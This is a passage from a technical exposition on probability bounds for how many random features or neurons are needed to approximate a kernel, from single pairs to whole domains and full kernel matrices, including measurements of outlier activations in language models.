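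One can also change the estimator so that Hoeffding's inequality applies. Kar and Karnick did this in *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels* (2012) for kernels of the form K(x, x′) = f(x·x′), where f has a power series Σ aₙsⁿ with no negative coefficients. If ω is a vector of random signs, (ω·x)(ω·x′) equals x·x′ in expectation. Multiplying the results for n independent sign vectors gives an unbiased estimate of (x·x′)ⁿ. For each random feature of the whole kernel, they draw a degree N at random and use N sign vectors.

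Kar and Karnick draw N with probability 1/2ᴺ⁺¹, whatever the kernel, and multiply the feature by √(a_N 2ᴺ⁺¹) to keep the estimate unbiased, where a_N is the coefficient of N in the series. If the absolute values of an input's coordinates add up to at most R, each factor ω·x is at most R, so the product of the two features is at most a_N 2ᴺ⁺¹R²ᴺ. When the series converges at 2R², Kar and Karnick bound this by the sum of all such terms, C = 2f(2R²), and obtain a failure probability of at most 2 exp(−mt²/(8C²)). Since C bounds a product of two features, it takes the place of B², and C² that of B⁴. The more obvious choice is to draw N with probability proportional to a_N, but the product could then be as large as a constant times R²ᴺ, which has no upper limit when R is above 1 and the series is infinite.

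For the exponential kernel f(s) = eˢ with R² = 2, C is 109 and the largest kernel value is 7.4. At an error of a tenth of that value and δ = 0.01, the published bound requires about 926,000 features. Much of that number is unnecessary, because the largest single term is 21.3, not 109, and the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality has a constant of 2 instead of 8. With both corrections, 8,800 features are enough.

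### Truncation and moment conditions

Kar and Karnick also describe a second method, which cuts off the power series after finitely many terms. For the exponential kernel above, dropping the terms above degree six changes each kernel value by at most 0.034. The random features then estimate the truncated kernel, so the truncation adds a bias to the sampling error, and increasing the width does not reduce that bias.

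Clipping the activations themselves also reduces B but introduces bias. Suppose a ReLU feature has Gaussian weights and a unit-length input, so that K(x, x) is 0.5, and the target error is 0.05. Clipping at 2.5 lowers the expectation by 0.011, which leaves 0.039 for the sampling error. Hoeffding's bound then requires 69,000 neurons, and no other clipping level reduces this number noticeably. Bernstein's bound depends less on B, so the clipping level can be higher. Clipping at 3.5 introduces a bias of 0.0004, and 6,200 neurons suffice, close to the 5,700 obtained from the exponential moment.

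Truncation can also be used in the proof alone, without changing the layer. The clipped and unclipped averages agree unless some neuron exceeds the clipping level, so we add the probability of that event to the failure probability. With a clipping level of 4.9 and half of δ reserved for this event, Bernstein's bound gives a width of about 7,900 for the unmodified ReLU layer.

For heavier tails, one can do without a maximum and assume only that some moments are finite. If the feature has a finite fourth moment, the product has a finite variance, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a width of (κ − 1)/(δε²). For the ReLU feature with ε = 0.1, this is a tolerable 50,000 at δ = 0.01 but 500 million at δ = 10⁻⁶. If the activation function is Lipschitz, a feature has as many finite moments as its weighted sum, so a condition on the weights is enough.

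*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves a theorem for networks with Lipschitz activation functions and independent, identically distributed weights with sufficiently many finite moments. For a single input, the distribution of the output differs from its Gaussian limit by at most an explicit constant times 1/√m. If the activation function is also bounded, weaker moment conditions suffice, so boundedness can partly compensate for heavy-tailed weights. The theorem concerns the distribution of the output, however, and gives no exponentially small failure probability for a kernel value.

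### A bound on one neuron and a bound on the whole vector

Normalisation layers provide a different kind of bound. RMSNorm, which many current language models use, divides a vector of m activations by its root mean square. Without learned gains, the resulting vector has length √m, so its kernel value with itself is exactly 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its kernel value with any other normalised vector lies between −1 and 1.

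This says little about any single neuron. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, prove that each coordinate after RMSNorm is at most √m, and a vector with one nonzero coordinate attains the limit. If we put B = √m into Hoeffding's bound, the width cancels in the wrong direction. The error bound is √(2m ln(2/δ)), which grows as the layer widens. At m = 4,096 and δ = 0.01 it is 208, for a kernel value that cannot exceed 1. (The normalised activations are also no longer independent, because each depends on the others through the common divisor.)

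If each of the m activations is at most B in absolute value, the activation vector has length at most B√m, and sign features reach this limit exactly. A bound on the length is appropriate when the inputs are the random sample, as in covariance estimation. When the neurons are the random sample, the bound depends on how evenly the length is spread across them.

Real normalisation layers usually multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain, so the limit on a coordinate becomes √m times the largest gain. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the sudden growth of a few activations in the language model Qwen3-4B to one layer, where unusually large gains and feed-forward weights line up and amplify the first token in the input. But gains are not the only cause of outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024)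 trained transformers with several types of normalisation layer, and outliers appeared with all of them. The version without learned gains had the highest kurtosis.

### How large activations are in trained networks

The scalar bounds apply to a trained layer if we estimate its learned kernel from a random sample of its neurons. For a fixed input, B is then the largest activation in the layer, and κ is the kurtosis across its neurons.

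In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models from eight families, plus three instruction-tuned variants, on the same 5,000 texts. The models' largest activations ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. In 22 of the 24 main models, the largest activation occurred in the residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer block adds its output. Twenty of the 24 had at least one *massive activation*, commonly defined as a coordinate above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token.

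| Model | Largest activation | Median for the same token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

Massive activations also occur outside language models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports them in vision transformers, the convolutional network ResNet18 and a small residual network trained on handwritten digits.

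The relative error is scale-invariant, so it depends on the ratio B²/k and not on the values in the second column of the table. For neurons sampled from a layer of M neurons, this ratio cannot exceed M, because the mean square is at least B²/M. A massive activation brings the ratio close to this limit. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with one coordinate at exactly 1,000 times the median and the others roughly Gaussian, that coordinate holds 99 percent of the squared length of the vector, and both B²/k and κ exceed 4,000. Making the coordinate a hundred times larger would hardly change either number.

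Kaul, Ma and colleagues measured the kurtosis directly in *From Attention to Activation* (2024). In a GPT2-style model they trained with 1.4 billion parameters, the average kurtosis across neurons was 1,657 for the first token and 352 for later ones. In their smallest model, with 60 million parameters, the values were 314 and 78. They subtracted the mean across neurons first, which makes little difference when that mean is near zero. *DartQuant* (2025) reports a kurtosis of 87.7 for Llama 2-7B, pooled over coordinates and samples, on the scale where a Gaussian has 0. The bulk of the distribution resembles a Laplace distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3 on that scale, so most of the 87.7 must come from the outliers.

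These figures describe many neurons on one input or pooled data. A single neuron's activations over many inputs can be distributed quite differently, because a neuron that is always huge has no heavy tail of its own. In protein language models, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds some layers in which individual dimensions are nearly Gaussian over the data. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures kurtosis per channel and finds values below 10 in linear-attention models but spikes above 30 in standard transformers. Such measurements matter for sampling inputs, but they do not determine how many neurons one needs.

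### Which bounds survive

With one massive activation in a layer of 4,096 neurons, none of the bounds is useful. For a relative error of 10 percent at one percent failure probability, Hoeffding's bound requires 4.4 billion random draws, Chebyshev's inequality 40 million and Bernstein's bound 4.4 million. Better inequalities would not help much, because even if we record a random half of the neurons, we have a 50 percent chance of missing the massive activation and underestimating K(x, x) by 99 percent. If we include it, we overestimate K(x, x) by almost a factor of two.

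*DartQuant* reports a lower kurtosis, but even the normal approximation would require about 60,000 draws at that kurtosis, and the layers of Llama 2-7B have only 4,096 coordinates. Widening the layer does not solve the problem if the outliers grow with it. Kaul and colleagues show that the kurtosis of a vector with one dominant coordinate is proportional to the width, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more neurons.

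Truncation would restore a small B but introduce a large bias. Chen and colleagues clipped activations at the 99.9th percentile before rounding them to 8 bits. In most of the models with medium or high peaks, the ratio of signal to error fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels, so the error had more than 90 percent of the energy of the activations. A kernel computed from the clipped values would have lost most of K(x, x). The models also depend on the large values. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, applied the same clipping level to a BERT model that decides whether a sentence answers a question, and accuracy fell from 89.7 to 50.5 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Clipping did not cause all of that loss, since 8-bit rounding alone reduced accuracy to 54.3 percent. Fahradyan and colleagues isolated the effect of the large values by setting only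 the top four activations in a small GPT model to zero. Accuracy dropped from 63.5 to 26.0 percent, while zeroing four random activations had no appreciable effect.

Fahradyan and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that replacing massive activations with their average over inputs does far less harm. This suggests a better remedy than clipping. A nearly constant coordinate adds nearly the same amount to every kernel value, so one can record it separately, or subtract its mean, and apply the bounds to the remaining neurons.

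Another remedy is to rotate the activation vectors. Applying the same rotation to all of them preserves every inner product, and hence the kernel, but spreads a dominant coordinate over all the others. Kaul and colleagues calculate that a suitable rotation reduces the kurtosis of such a vector to 3. If we measure random Gaussian projections of the vector instead of individual neurons, about 2,300 measurements are enough for a relative error of 10 percent, at any width and for any distribution of activations. The only bound needed is on the vector's length. However, computing a projection requires the entire vector, so the method does not work when only some of the neurons can be recorded.

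Training can also prevent the outliers. Kaul and colleagues changed the attention function and made the optimiser work in rotated coordinates, which lowered the kurtosis of the 1.4-billion-parameter model to about 3 with no loss in accuracy. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) moved the normalisation layers to the end of each block, among other changes. Their models matched the performance of a standard design at up to 8 billion parameters, and the kurtosis of some activations was orders of magnitude lower. In models with 7 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 by adding a normalisation at the end of each block, and to 153 by replacing normalisation with a tanh-like function. Prediction quality was as good or slightly better in both cases.

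In a layer of 4,096 neurons with roughly Gaussian activations, the largest activation is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so B²/k is about 14. For the same 10 percent error, Bernstein's bound then requires about 2,600 neurons, which is fewer than the layer has, while Hoeffding's bound still requires 53,000.

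## All pairs of inputs at once

The bounds so far cover a single pair of inputs, but a kernel method uses a kernel value for every pair in the data set. A data set of 60,000 images has about 1.8 billion pairs, counting each image paired with itself. If every kernel value had a one percent chance of missing its target by more than t, we would expect about 18 million misses.

### A finite list of inputs

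The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the *union bound*. It does not require the events to be independent, and the errors in a kernel matrix are not. To cover N pairs with a total failure probability of δ, we allow each pair a failure probability of δ/N. Hoeffding's bound then gives a sufficient width of

m ≥ 2B⁴ ln(2N/δ)/t², where N = n(n + 1)/2 for n inputs.

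For features bounded by 1, with t = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, one pair needs about 1,060 neurons and all pairs among 60,000 inputs need about 5,300.

The increase is small because the bound on each pair's failure probability falls exponentially with the width. With these numbers, every 460 additional neurons divide the bound by ten. Covering 1.8 billion pairs takes a little over nine such divisions, or about 4,260 additional neurons. A million inputs would require a total width of about 6,450. With Chebyshev's inequality, the same 60,000 inputs would require 18 trillion neurons.

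The union bound is wasteful when pairs tend to fail together, as pairs of near-duplicate images do. But covering all pairs is at least as hard as covering one, so the waste in this example is at most a factor of five.

Bernstein's inequality combines with the union bound in the same way and gives each pair an error bound that depends on its own variance. With the failure probability divided among 1.8 billion pairs, Hoeffding's bound for a layer of 5,322 sign neurons is 0.1 for every pair, while Bernstein's bound for a pair with k = 0.99 is 0.018.

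We can add inputs after drawing the weights, as long as the new inputs do not depend on them. At the same width, a new test image has at most a 3 in 10 million chance of an error above 0.1 with any of the 60,000 training images. We could add 30,000 such images before the total reached one percent. As with a single pair, the bound does not cover inputs that someone chooses after seeing the weights. An optimiser that searches over pixels can end anywhere in the domain, so we need a uniform bound over the whole domain.

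### From a list to a whole domain

On a continuous domain, the sum in the union bound diverges because there are infinitely many pairs. However, if the features are smooth, neighbouring pairs have almost the same error, so it is enough to check a finite set of representatives.

The covering argument chooses finitely many centres so that every input lies within distance r of one of them. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound keep the error below t/2 at all pairs of centres. For other inputs, we need a Lipschitz constant Λ, which limits how fast the error Kₘ − K can change as one input moves. Moving both inputs to their nearest centres changes the error by at most 2Λr. If 2Λr is also below t/2, the error is below t for all pairs of inputs.

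Covering a ball of radius R in d dimensions with balls of radius r takes at most (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ centres. This number is very large for images, but the required width depends on it only through its logarithm, d ln(1 + 2R/r), so the dimension enters the width as a factor rather than an exponent. For pairs of inputs the factor is 2d, because each input has its own centre.

This argument does not apply to sign features, because their kernel jumps whenever an input crosses the boundary where some neuron changes sign. Proofs for discontinuous features usually count regions instead of balls. Rahimi and Recht do this in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) for features that record which cell of a random grid contains the input. They divide the domain into regions on which every feature is constant.

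### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht's better-known theorem concerns kernels that depend only on x − x′, such as the Gaussian kernel. By Bochner's theorem, any continuous kernel of this type with K(x, x) = 1 is the expectation of cos(ω·(x − x′)) for some distribution of the frequency vector ω. Drawing m frequencies from that distribution gives the paired sine and cosine features described earlier. For each frequency, the product of the two sines and the product of the two cosines add up to cos(ω·(x − x′)), which lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's bound for one pair of inputs is therefore the same as for neurons with B = 1, except that m is now the number of frequencies.

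Because the error depends only on x − x′, we can cover the set of differences, which has d dimensions instead of 2d. If the domain has diameter ℓ, at most (4ℓ/r)ᵈ balls are enough. Let ρ be the root mean square length of ω, which is √d/s for a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth s. Rahimi and Recht control the Lipschitz constant by applying Markov's inequality to its square. The total failure probability is then at most

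2(4ℓ/r)ᵈ exp(−mt²/8) + (2rρ/t)².

The first term falls as r grows and the second rises. Balancing them gives the published bound,

P(largest error ≥ t) ≤ 256 (ρℓ/t)² exp(−mt²/(4(d + 2))).

Solving for the width gives m ≥ (4(d + 2)/t²) [2 ln(ρℓ/t) + ln(256/δ)]. The dimension multiplies both logarithms, whereas the bound for a single pair has no dimension factor. Multiplying ln(256/δ) by the dimension is avoidable, as we discuss later.

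Sutherland and Schneider tightened the result by optimising r exactly, which reduces the constant from 256 to at most 66, and by using Bernstein's inequality at the centres whenever it gives a tighter bound. For the Gaussian kernel, the variance of one term never exceeds 1/2, so Bernstein's inequality multiplies the required width by 1/2 + t/3. The smaller constant has much less effect on the width because it is inside a logarithm.

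Sriperumbudur and Szabó (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features*, replaced the covering argument by treating the largest error over the domain as a single random quantity that depends on m independent frequencies. Replacing one frequency changes this quantity by at most 2/m. McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's to functions of independent variables, then implies that the largest error exceeds its mean by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/m) with probability at most δ. The δ term is therefore the same as for a single pair, with no factor of d.

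To bound the mean, Sriperumbudur and Szabó first attach a random sign to each term. This step, called symmetrisation, at most doubles the quantity to be bounded. They then use Dudley's entropy integral, which covers the domain with nets at every scale. A chain of successively finer centres links a coarse centre to each point. The finer nets have more centres, but the steps between them are shorter, so the error changes less at each step. The sum over all scales converges, and the mean is at most a constant times √(d ln ℓ/m) for a fixed kernel and a large domain. The earlier bounds contain ln(1/t) because they use a single net, which has to be finer for smaller t.

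The older bound also depends only logarithmically on the diameter if we fix t and δ and solve for the width, as Rahimi and Recht did. The newer proof removes the extra ln(1/t) and the factor of d on ln(1/δ). Sriperumbudur and Szabó describe the newer bound as an improvement from a linear to a logarithmic dependence on the diameter, and *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* (2025) calls it an exponential improvement. This comparison is unfair to the older bound, whose dependence on the diameter is linear only if we set t to a multiple of ℓ√(ln m/m) and then read off the probability.

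Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable, because no finite number of frequencies can approximate the Gaussian kernel over all of space. The kernel goes to zero away from the origin, while a finite sum of cosines comes arbitrarily close to its maximum at points arbitrarily far from the origin. Sriperumbudur and Szabó cite older results on empirical characteristic functions, according to which the diameter may grow at any rate slower than exponentially in m, but in general no faster.

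The table shows how the constants affect the number of frequencies required for a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 in ten dimensions, on a domain of diameter 10, again with t = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Bound | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| One pair, Hoeffding | 1,060 |
| Whole domain, covering, constant 256 | 104,000 |
| Whole domain, covering, constant 66 | 97,500 |
| Whole domain, covering with Bernstein | 46,700 |
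| Whole domain, entropy integral | 21.6 million |

The entropy integral has the best rate, but in this example it gives by far the largest figure and would improve on the Bernstein version only for errors below 10⁻²³⁰⁰. Making the domain ten times wider raises the Bernstein figure from 46,700 to about 56,500, so the diameter also has little effect on the older bound.

Sriperumbudur and Szabó also found gaps in the 2007 proof. For example, the proof treats the point where the error is steepest as fixed, although that point depends on the random frequencies. One can repair this step by bounding the slope everywhere by the average length of the frequencies plus its expectation. This at most doubles ρ, which adds about six percent to the 104,000. The proof also needs a convex domain, but one can replace any domain with its convex hull, which has the same diameter.

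Sutherland and Schneider compared the bounds with measured errors for a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 on the interval from −3 to 3. They found all of the bounds "fairly loose", although the largest error shrank like 1/√m. Their own entropy bound on the average largest error was too loose to fit on the plot. At 500 frequencies it gives 22.5, although the error cannot exceed 2. They did not repeat the comparison in higher dimensions because finding the largest error reliably already takes a lot of computation in two. The mean squared error over random pairs is much easier to compute, and its square root at 500 frequencies is 0.026.

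The version with a single cosine and a random phase per frequency needs its own theorem because its error also depends on x + x′, so the net has to cover pairs of inputs. In the ten-dimensional example, Sutherland and Schneider's Bernstein bound requires 184,000 random-phase features, compared with 93,000 for the paired version, which has two features per frequency. *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (2026) uses the theorem for random phases. Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, also define their features with random phases, but they quote the bound for the paired version. Using the paired bound does not affect the growth rate they derive, but it would matter for an actual feature count. Without Bernstein's inequality, the quoted bound gives 195,000 features in the example and the random-phase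 theorem gives 729,000.

### A bounded neural layer on a sphere

The kernel of a neural layer usually depends on more than x − x′, so the net has to cover pairs here too. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, prove a uniform bound of this kind. Their inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d. Each weight is Gaussian with variance 1/d and each neuron has a standard Gaussian bias, so w·x is a standard Gaussian variable and the weight vectors have length close to 1. The activation function must be bounded by B and have a slope of at most L, which includes tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair on the sphere has an error of at most t if

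m ≥ (8B⁴(2d + 1)/t²) [ln((4d + 2)/δ) + (2d/(2d + 1)) ln(6LB/(t√d))].

(The lemma also places an upper limit on δ, which is far above 1 in the example below.)

The proof follows the covering argument. A net of at most (3√d/r)ᵈ centres covers the sphere, and Hoeffding's inequality with error t/2 applies at every pair of centres. The slope of the error with respect to one input is at most LB times the average length of the weight vectors, plus LB times the expected length. Its expectation is therefore at most 2LB, and Markov's inequality bounds the chance that the slope is too large for the net. Altogether, the failure probability is at most

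2(3√d/r)²ᵈ exp(−mt²/(8B⁴)) + 8rLB/t,

and choosing the best r gives the lemma.

For B = L = 1, d = 784 (the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image), t = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front is 8 × 1,569/0.01, or 1,255,200. The two terms in brackets are 12.657 and 0.762. Multiplying their sum by the factor gives 16.8 million neurons, about 3,200 times the 5,300 that suffice for all pairs among 60,000 inputs.

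Halving the error at the centres accounts for a factor of 4 in this ratio, because the width scales as 1/t². The remaining factor of about 790 comes from the number of pairs. The best r is about 0.000125 on a sphere of radius 28, so the net has some 10⁴⁵⁶⁹ centres. The natural logarithm of the number of pairs of centres is about 21,000, compared with 21 for 1.8 billion pairs.

### How much of the gap is real

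Markov's inequality is the easiest part of the proof to improve. It forces the net to be so fine because r has to be proportional to δ to keep the second term below one percent. As a result, the lemma multiplies ln(1/δ) by 2d + 1. Reducing δ from one percent to one in a million adds 11.6 million neurons, compared with about 1,800 for a single pair.

The slope is very unlikely to be large. The average length of a million Gaussian weight vectors in 784 dimensions is almost exactly 1, so we can take 2.01 as the limit on the slope while adding almost nothing to the probability of failure. A net with r = 0.012 is then fine enough, and the required width falls to 10.6 million. If we allow 95 percent of the error at the centres and only 5 percent for the movement between them, the net must be finer, but the required width drops further, to 3.7 million.

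This argument still uses a single scale and a worst-case slope. When an input moves a short distance, the weighted sum in a typical neuron changes by only about 1/√d of that distance, because a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to the movement. We can estimate the benefit of a sharper argument by treating the errors at all pairs as jointly Gaussian. The Sudakov–Fernique comparison theorem then bounds the expected largest error by √(8d/m) for any activation function with B = L = 1. Allowing for a one percent failure probability gives a width of about 680,000. The Gaussian approximation is not a theorem about finite layers, but it suggests that the proof requires a width at least 25 times larger than necessary.

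However, a layer of sine neurons shows that part of the gap is real. These neurons satisfy the lemma's conditions with B = L = 1. Fix an input x, let aⱼ be the activation of neuron j on x, and let cⱼ be that neuron's average slope over random inputs, which depends on its bias. Someone who knows the weights can add up the vectors aⱼcⱼwⱼ and place x′ on the sphere in the direction of the sum or opposite to it. This shifts each wⱼ·x′ slightly in the direction that changes the kernel value the most. The sum has length about √(qm), where q is the average of aⱼ²cⱼ², here 0.097. To first order, the resulting error is √(qd/m).

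At a width of 5,300, that error is about 0.12. A layer wide enough for every pair among 60,000 fixed images is therefore not wide enough for an input that someone designs after seeing the weights. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 7,600 neurons, and a search over both inputs could only find a larger error. The estimated width grows in proportion to d/t², so the factor of d in the lemma is not an artefact of the proof.

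| What the width covers | Neurons |
|---|---|
| One pair | 1,060 |
| All pairs among 60,000 fixed inputs | 5,300 |
| Whole sphere, lower estimate for sine neurons | 7,600 |
| Whole sphere, errors treated as Gaussian | 680,000 |
| Whole sphere, covering with the improvements above | 3.7 million |
| Whole sphere, lemma as published | 16.8 million |

The true requirement for the whole sphere is probably between 7,600 and 680,000, and even the upper end is a small fraction of the lemma's figure. Inputs chosen independently of the weights don't need a bound over the whole sphere, so the relevant number for them is 5,300.

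### Data in a subspace

Real inputs rarely fill the whole sphere. Tansley and colleagues show that if the data lie in a subspace, the subspace's dimension can replace d in the width requirement. This is because a neuron's output depends only on the part of its weight vector that lies in the subspace. The projection of a Gaussian vector onto a subspace is also Gaussian, so after rescaling, the layer is identical to one with fewer input dimensions. For a subspace of 30 dimensions, the lemma requires about 574,000 neurons instead of 16.8 million.

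Any n inputs span a subspace of at most n dimensions, so the replacement always helps when there are fewer inputs than pixels. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, it helps only if the images lie in a subspace of fewer than 784 dimensions, and the result requires them to lie in it exactly. With a worst-case slope of 2, two inputs of length 28 that each lie 0.01 away from the subspace could add 0.04 to the error, a large share of the 0.1 allowed.

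## The whole kernel matrix: matrix Bernstein bounds

A union bound shows that every entry of the kernel matrix is close to its target, but the operator norm of the error Kₘ − K can still be large. Adding up the entrywise errors gives a bound on the norm, but usually overstates the required width by a large factor. The matrix Bernstein inequality bounds the norm directly.

### How small errors add up

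Suppose that 1,000 inputs form ten groups of 100 identical inputs, a simple stand-in for near-duplicates, and that inputs from different groups are perpendicular. With sign features, the population kernel is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, so the kernel matrix has ten eigenvalues equal to 100 and the rest equal to zero. Its *intrinsic dimension*, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, is 1,000/100 = 10.

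Within a group, the empirical kernel is exactly 1. In the block for two different groups, all 10,000 entries have the same error. If that error is +0.01 for every pair of groups, the operator norm of the whole error matrix is 9. If instead all 499,500 pairs of inputs had errors of size 0.01 with independent random signs, most of the errors would cancel and the norm would be about 0.63.

The norm can also be written in terms of scalar averages. For a unit vector u,

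uᵀKₘu = (1/m) Σⱼ (zⱼ·u)²,

and the operator norm of Kₘ − K is the largest error in this average over all directions u. For one direction fixed in advance, the scalar Bernstein inequality applies. Each term lies between 0 and nB², because zⱼ has n coordinates of absolute value at most B, and the variance of a term is at most nB²‖K‖. In the example, with an allowed error of 10 (a tenth of the largest eigenvalue) and δ = 0.01, about 11,000 neurons are enough for one direction.

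We could cover all directions with a net, as in the previous section. The standard net on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions has up to 9¹⁰⁰⁰ points, so the required width rises to about 18 million, compared with 26,000 using matrix Bernstein.

### The inequality and its two terms

Let X₁, …, Xₘ be independent symmetric n by n matrices with mean zero, none with an operator norm above L, and let Y be their sum. The matrix variance is

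v = ‖Σⱼ E Xⱼ²‖.

The matrix Bernstein inequality, as Joel Tropp gives it in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, is

P(‖Y‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n exp(−(t²/2)/(v + Lt/3)).

For n = 1 this is the scalar inequality. The only other change is the factor n in front, which adds ln n to the logarithm in the required width.

For a fixed unit vector u, uᵀE[Y²]u is the mean squared length of Yu, so the matrix variance v is the largest mean squared length over all fixed directions. It never exceeds the mean of ‖Y‖², so a valid bound on the norm cannot be much smaller than √v. We add up the expected squares before taking the norm, so v is smaller when neurons disturb different directions than when they all disturb the same one. The cruder quantity mL² is the value v would have if every neuron always had its largest possible effect in the same direction.

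The range term Lt/3 allows for a single neuron with an unusually large outer product. It dominates when t is above 3v/L, and the tail probability then falls only exponentially in t, as in the scalar case.

### Proof through the matrix exponential

The scalar proof applies Markov's inequality to the exponential of the sum. For a symmetric matrix, the exponential exp(Y) has the same eigenvectors as Y, and each eigenvalue μ becomes exp(μ). All of these are positive, so the largest is at most their sum, the trace. For any θ > 0,

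P(λ_max(Y) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−θt) · E tr exp(θY).

The next step in the scalar proof fails for matrices. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials only if the matrices commute, and outer products of different activation vectors generally don't. A theorem by Elliott Lieb gets around this. It shows that, for a fixed symmetric matrix H, the function tr exp(H + log A) is concave in the positive definite matrix A. We can therefore use Jensen's inequality to move the expectation inside for one neuron at a time, which gives

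E tr exp(θY) ≤ tr exp(Σⱼ log E exp(θXⱼ)).

From here the argument follows the scalar proof closely. The function (exp(θx) − 1 − θx)/x² increases with x, so we can replace it by its value at L. The linear term vanishes in expectation, and for θ < 3/L the result is

log E exp(θXⱼ) ≼ g(θ) E Xⱼ², with g(θ) = (θ²/2)/(1 − θL/3),

where A ≼ C means that C − A has no negative eigenvalues. The trace of an n by n matrix exponential is at most n times its largest eigenvalue, so the tail probability is at most n exp(−θt + g(θ)v). Setting θ = t/(v + Lt/3) gives the inequality for the largest eigenvalue. The same argument for −Y covers the smallest and doubles the probability.

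Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, formalised this proof, including Lieb's theorem, in the proof assistant Lean. The Lean version has 4n where Tropp's has 2n, which makes little difference inside a logarithm.

### Width for a kernel matrix

For the average of outer products, Xⱼ = (zⱼzⱼᵀ − K)/m. The norm of zzᵀ is ‖z‖², which is at most nB², so L is at most 2nB²/m. For the variance, note that the square of zzᵀ is ‖z‖²zzᵀ. Its expectation is at most nB²K, so v is at most nB²‖K‖/m. Hence

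P(‖Kₘ − K‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n exp(−(mt²/2)/(nB²‖K‖ + 2nB²t/3)).

Now suppose that K has a unit diagonal, so that its intrinsic dimension r is n/‖K‖, and write the error as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue, t = ε‖K‖. The sufficient width is

m ≥ 2B²r (1 + 2ε/3) ln(2n/δ)/ε².

With 1,000 inputs, B = 1, r = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 2 × 10 × 1.067 × 12.2/0.01, or about 26,000 neurons.

Tropp presents the same calculation for random features, following David Lopez-Paz and co-workers, but the printed version contains two slips. One is that it bounds ‖z‖² by bN, where b is the activation bound and N the number of inputs. A vector with N coordinates of size at most b has squared length at most b²N, so every b in the result should be b². This makes no difference for sign features, but b is √2 for the random-phase cosine features in the same chapter. In our example, the printed width for a small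 average error, 2br ln(2n)/ε² in our notation, is about 21,500 features, and the correct width is about 30,400. A unit diagonal forces b to be at least 1, so this slip never makes the printed width too large.

The other slip is in the average error. In our notation, the corrected bound is

E‖Kₘ − K‖ ≤ √(2B²n‖K‖ ln(2n)/m) + 2B²n ln(2n)/(3m).

If m is 2B²r ln(2n)/ε², the first term equals ε‖K‖ and the second equals ε²‖K‖/3, so the expected relative error is at most ε + ε²/3. At ε = 0.1 this bound is 10.3 percent, and in the example a width of about 15,200 is enough to achieve it. The monograph incorrectly gives ε + ε⁻², which would make the bound 10,010 percent. The width of 26,000 above is for a stronger guarantee, which holds in 99 percent of initialisations.

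When the diagonal entries are not 1, B² in the width formula is divided by their average. This gives the scale-free ratio from the section on activation size, which enters to the first power, as in the range term of the scalar Bernstein bound. The proof uses B only to bound the length of z, so we can replace nB² by the largest possible ‖z‖². This helps when a neuron responds strongly to only a few of the inputs, because B can then be large while z is short.

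ReLU features with Gaussian weights have no such maximum. Tropp bounds the root-mean-square error for them by replacing L with the root mean square of the largest summand. The constants are larger, by a factor of 1.6 in the variance term and 33 in the range term.

### Comparison with the entrywise bound

The entrywise route starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm. If every entry has an error of at most ε‖K‖/n, the Frobenius norm is at most ε‖K‖. For a unit diagonal, the allowed error per entry is ε/r. Hoeffding's bound and the union bound over N = n(n + 1)/2 pairs then give

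m ≥ 2B⁴r² ln(2N/δ)/ε².

In the example, each entry must be accurate to 0.01, which takes about 368,000 neurons. The entrywise bound grows with the square of the intrinsic dimension, while the matrix bound grows linearly with it. The table compares the two bounds for 1,000 inputs, with the other values unchanged.

| Intrinsic dimension | Largest eigenvalue | Matrix Bernstein | Entrywise |
|---|---|---|---|
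| 1 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 100 | 26,000 | 368,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 260,000 | 36.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.6 million | 3.7 billion |

The methods give nearly the same bound for a matrix of intrinsic dimension 1, because the entries of such a matrix can all be too large or all be too small.

Part of the 368,000 comes from handling the entries separately. We can instead treat the whole matrix as one long vector and apply McDiarmid's inequality to its Frobenius norm. The mean of this norm is at most nB²/√m, and replacing one neuron changes it by at most √2·nB²/m. The resulting width is (B²r/ε)²(1 + √ln(1/δ))², or about 99,000 in the example. This width has no log n factor, so it is smaller than the matrix Bernstein width when r is 1 or 2, but it still grows with r².

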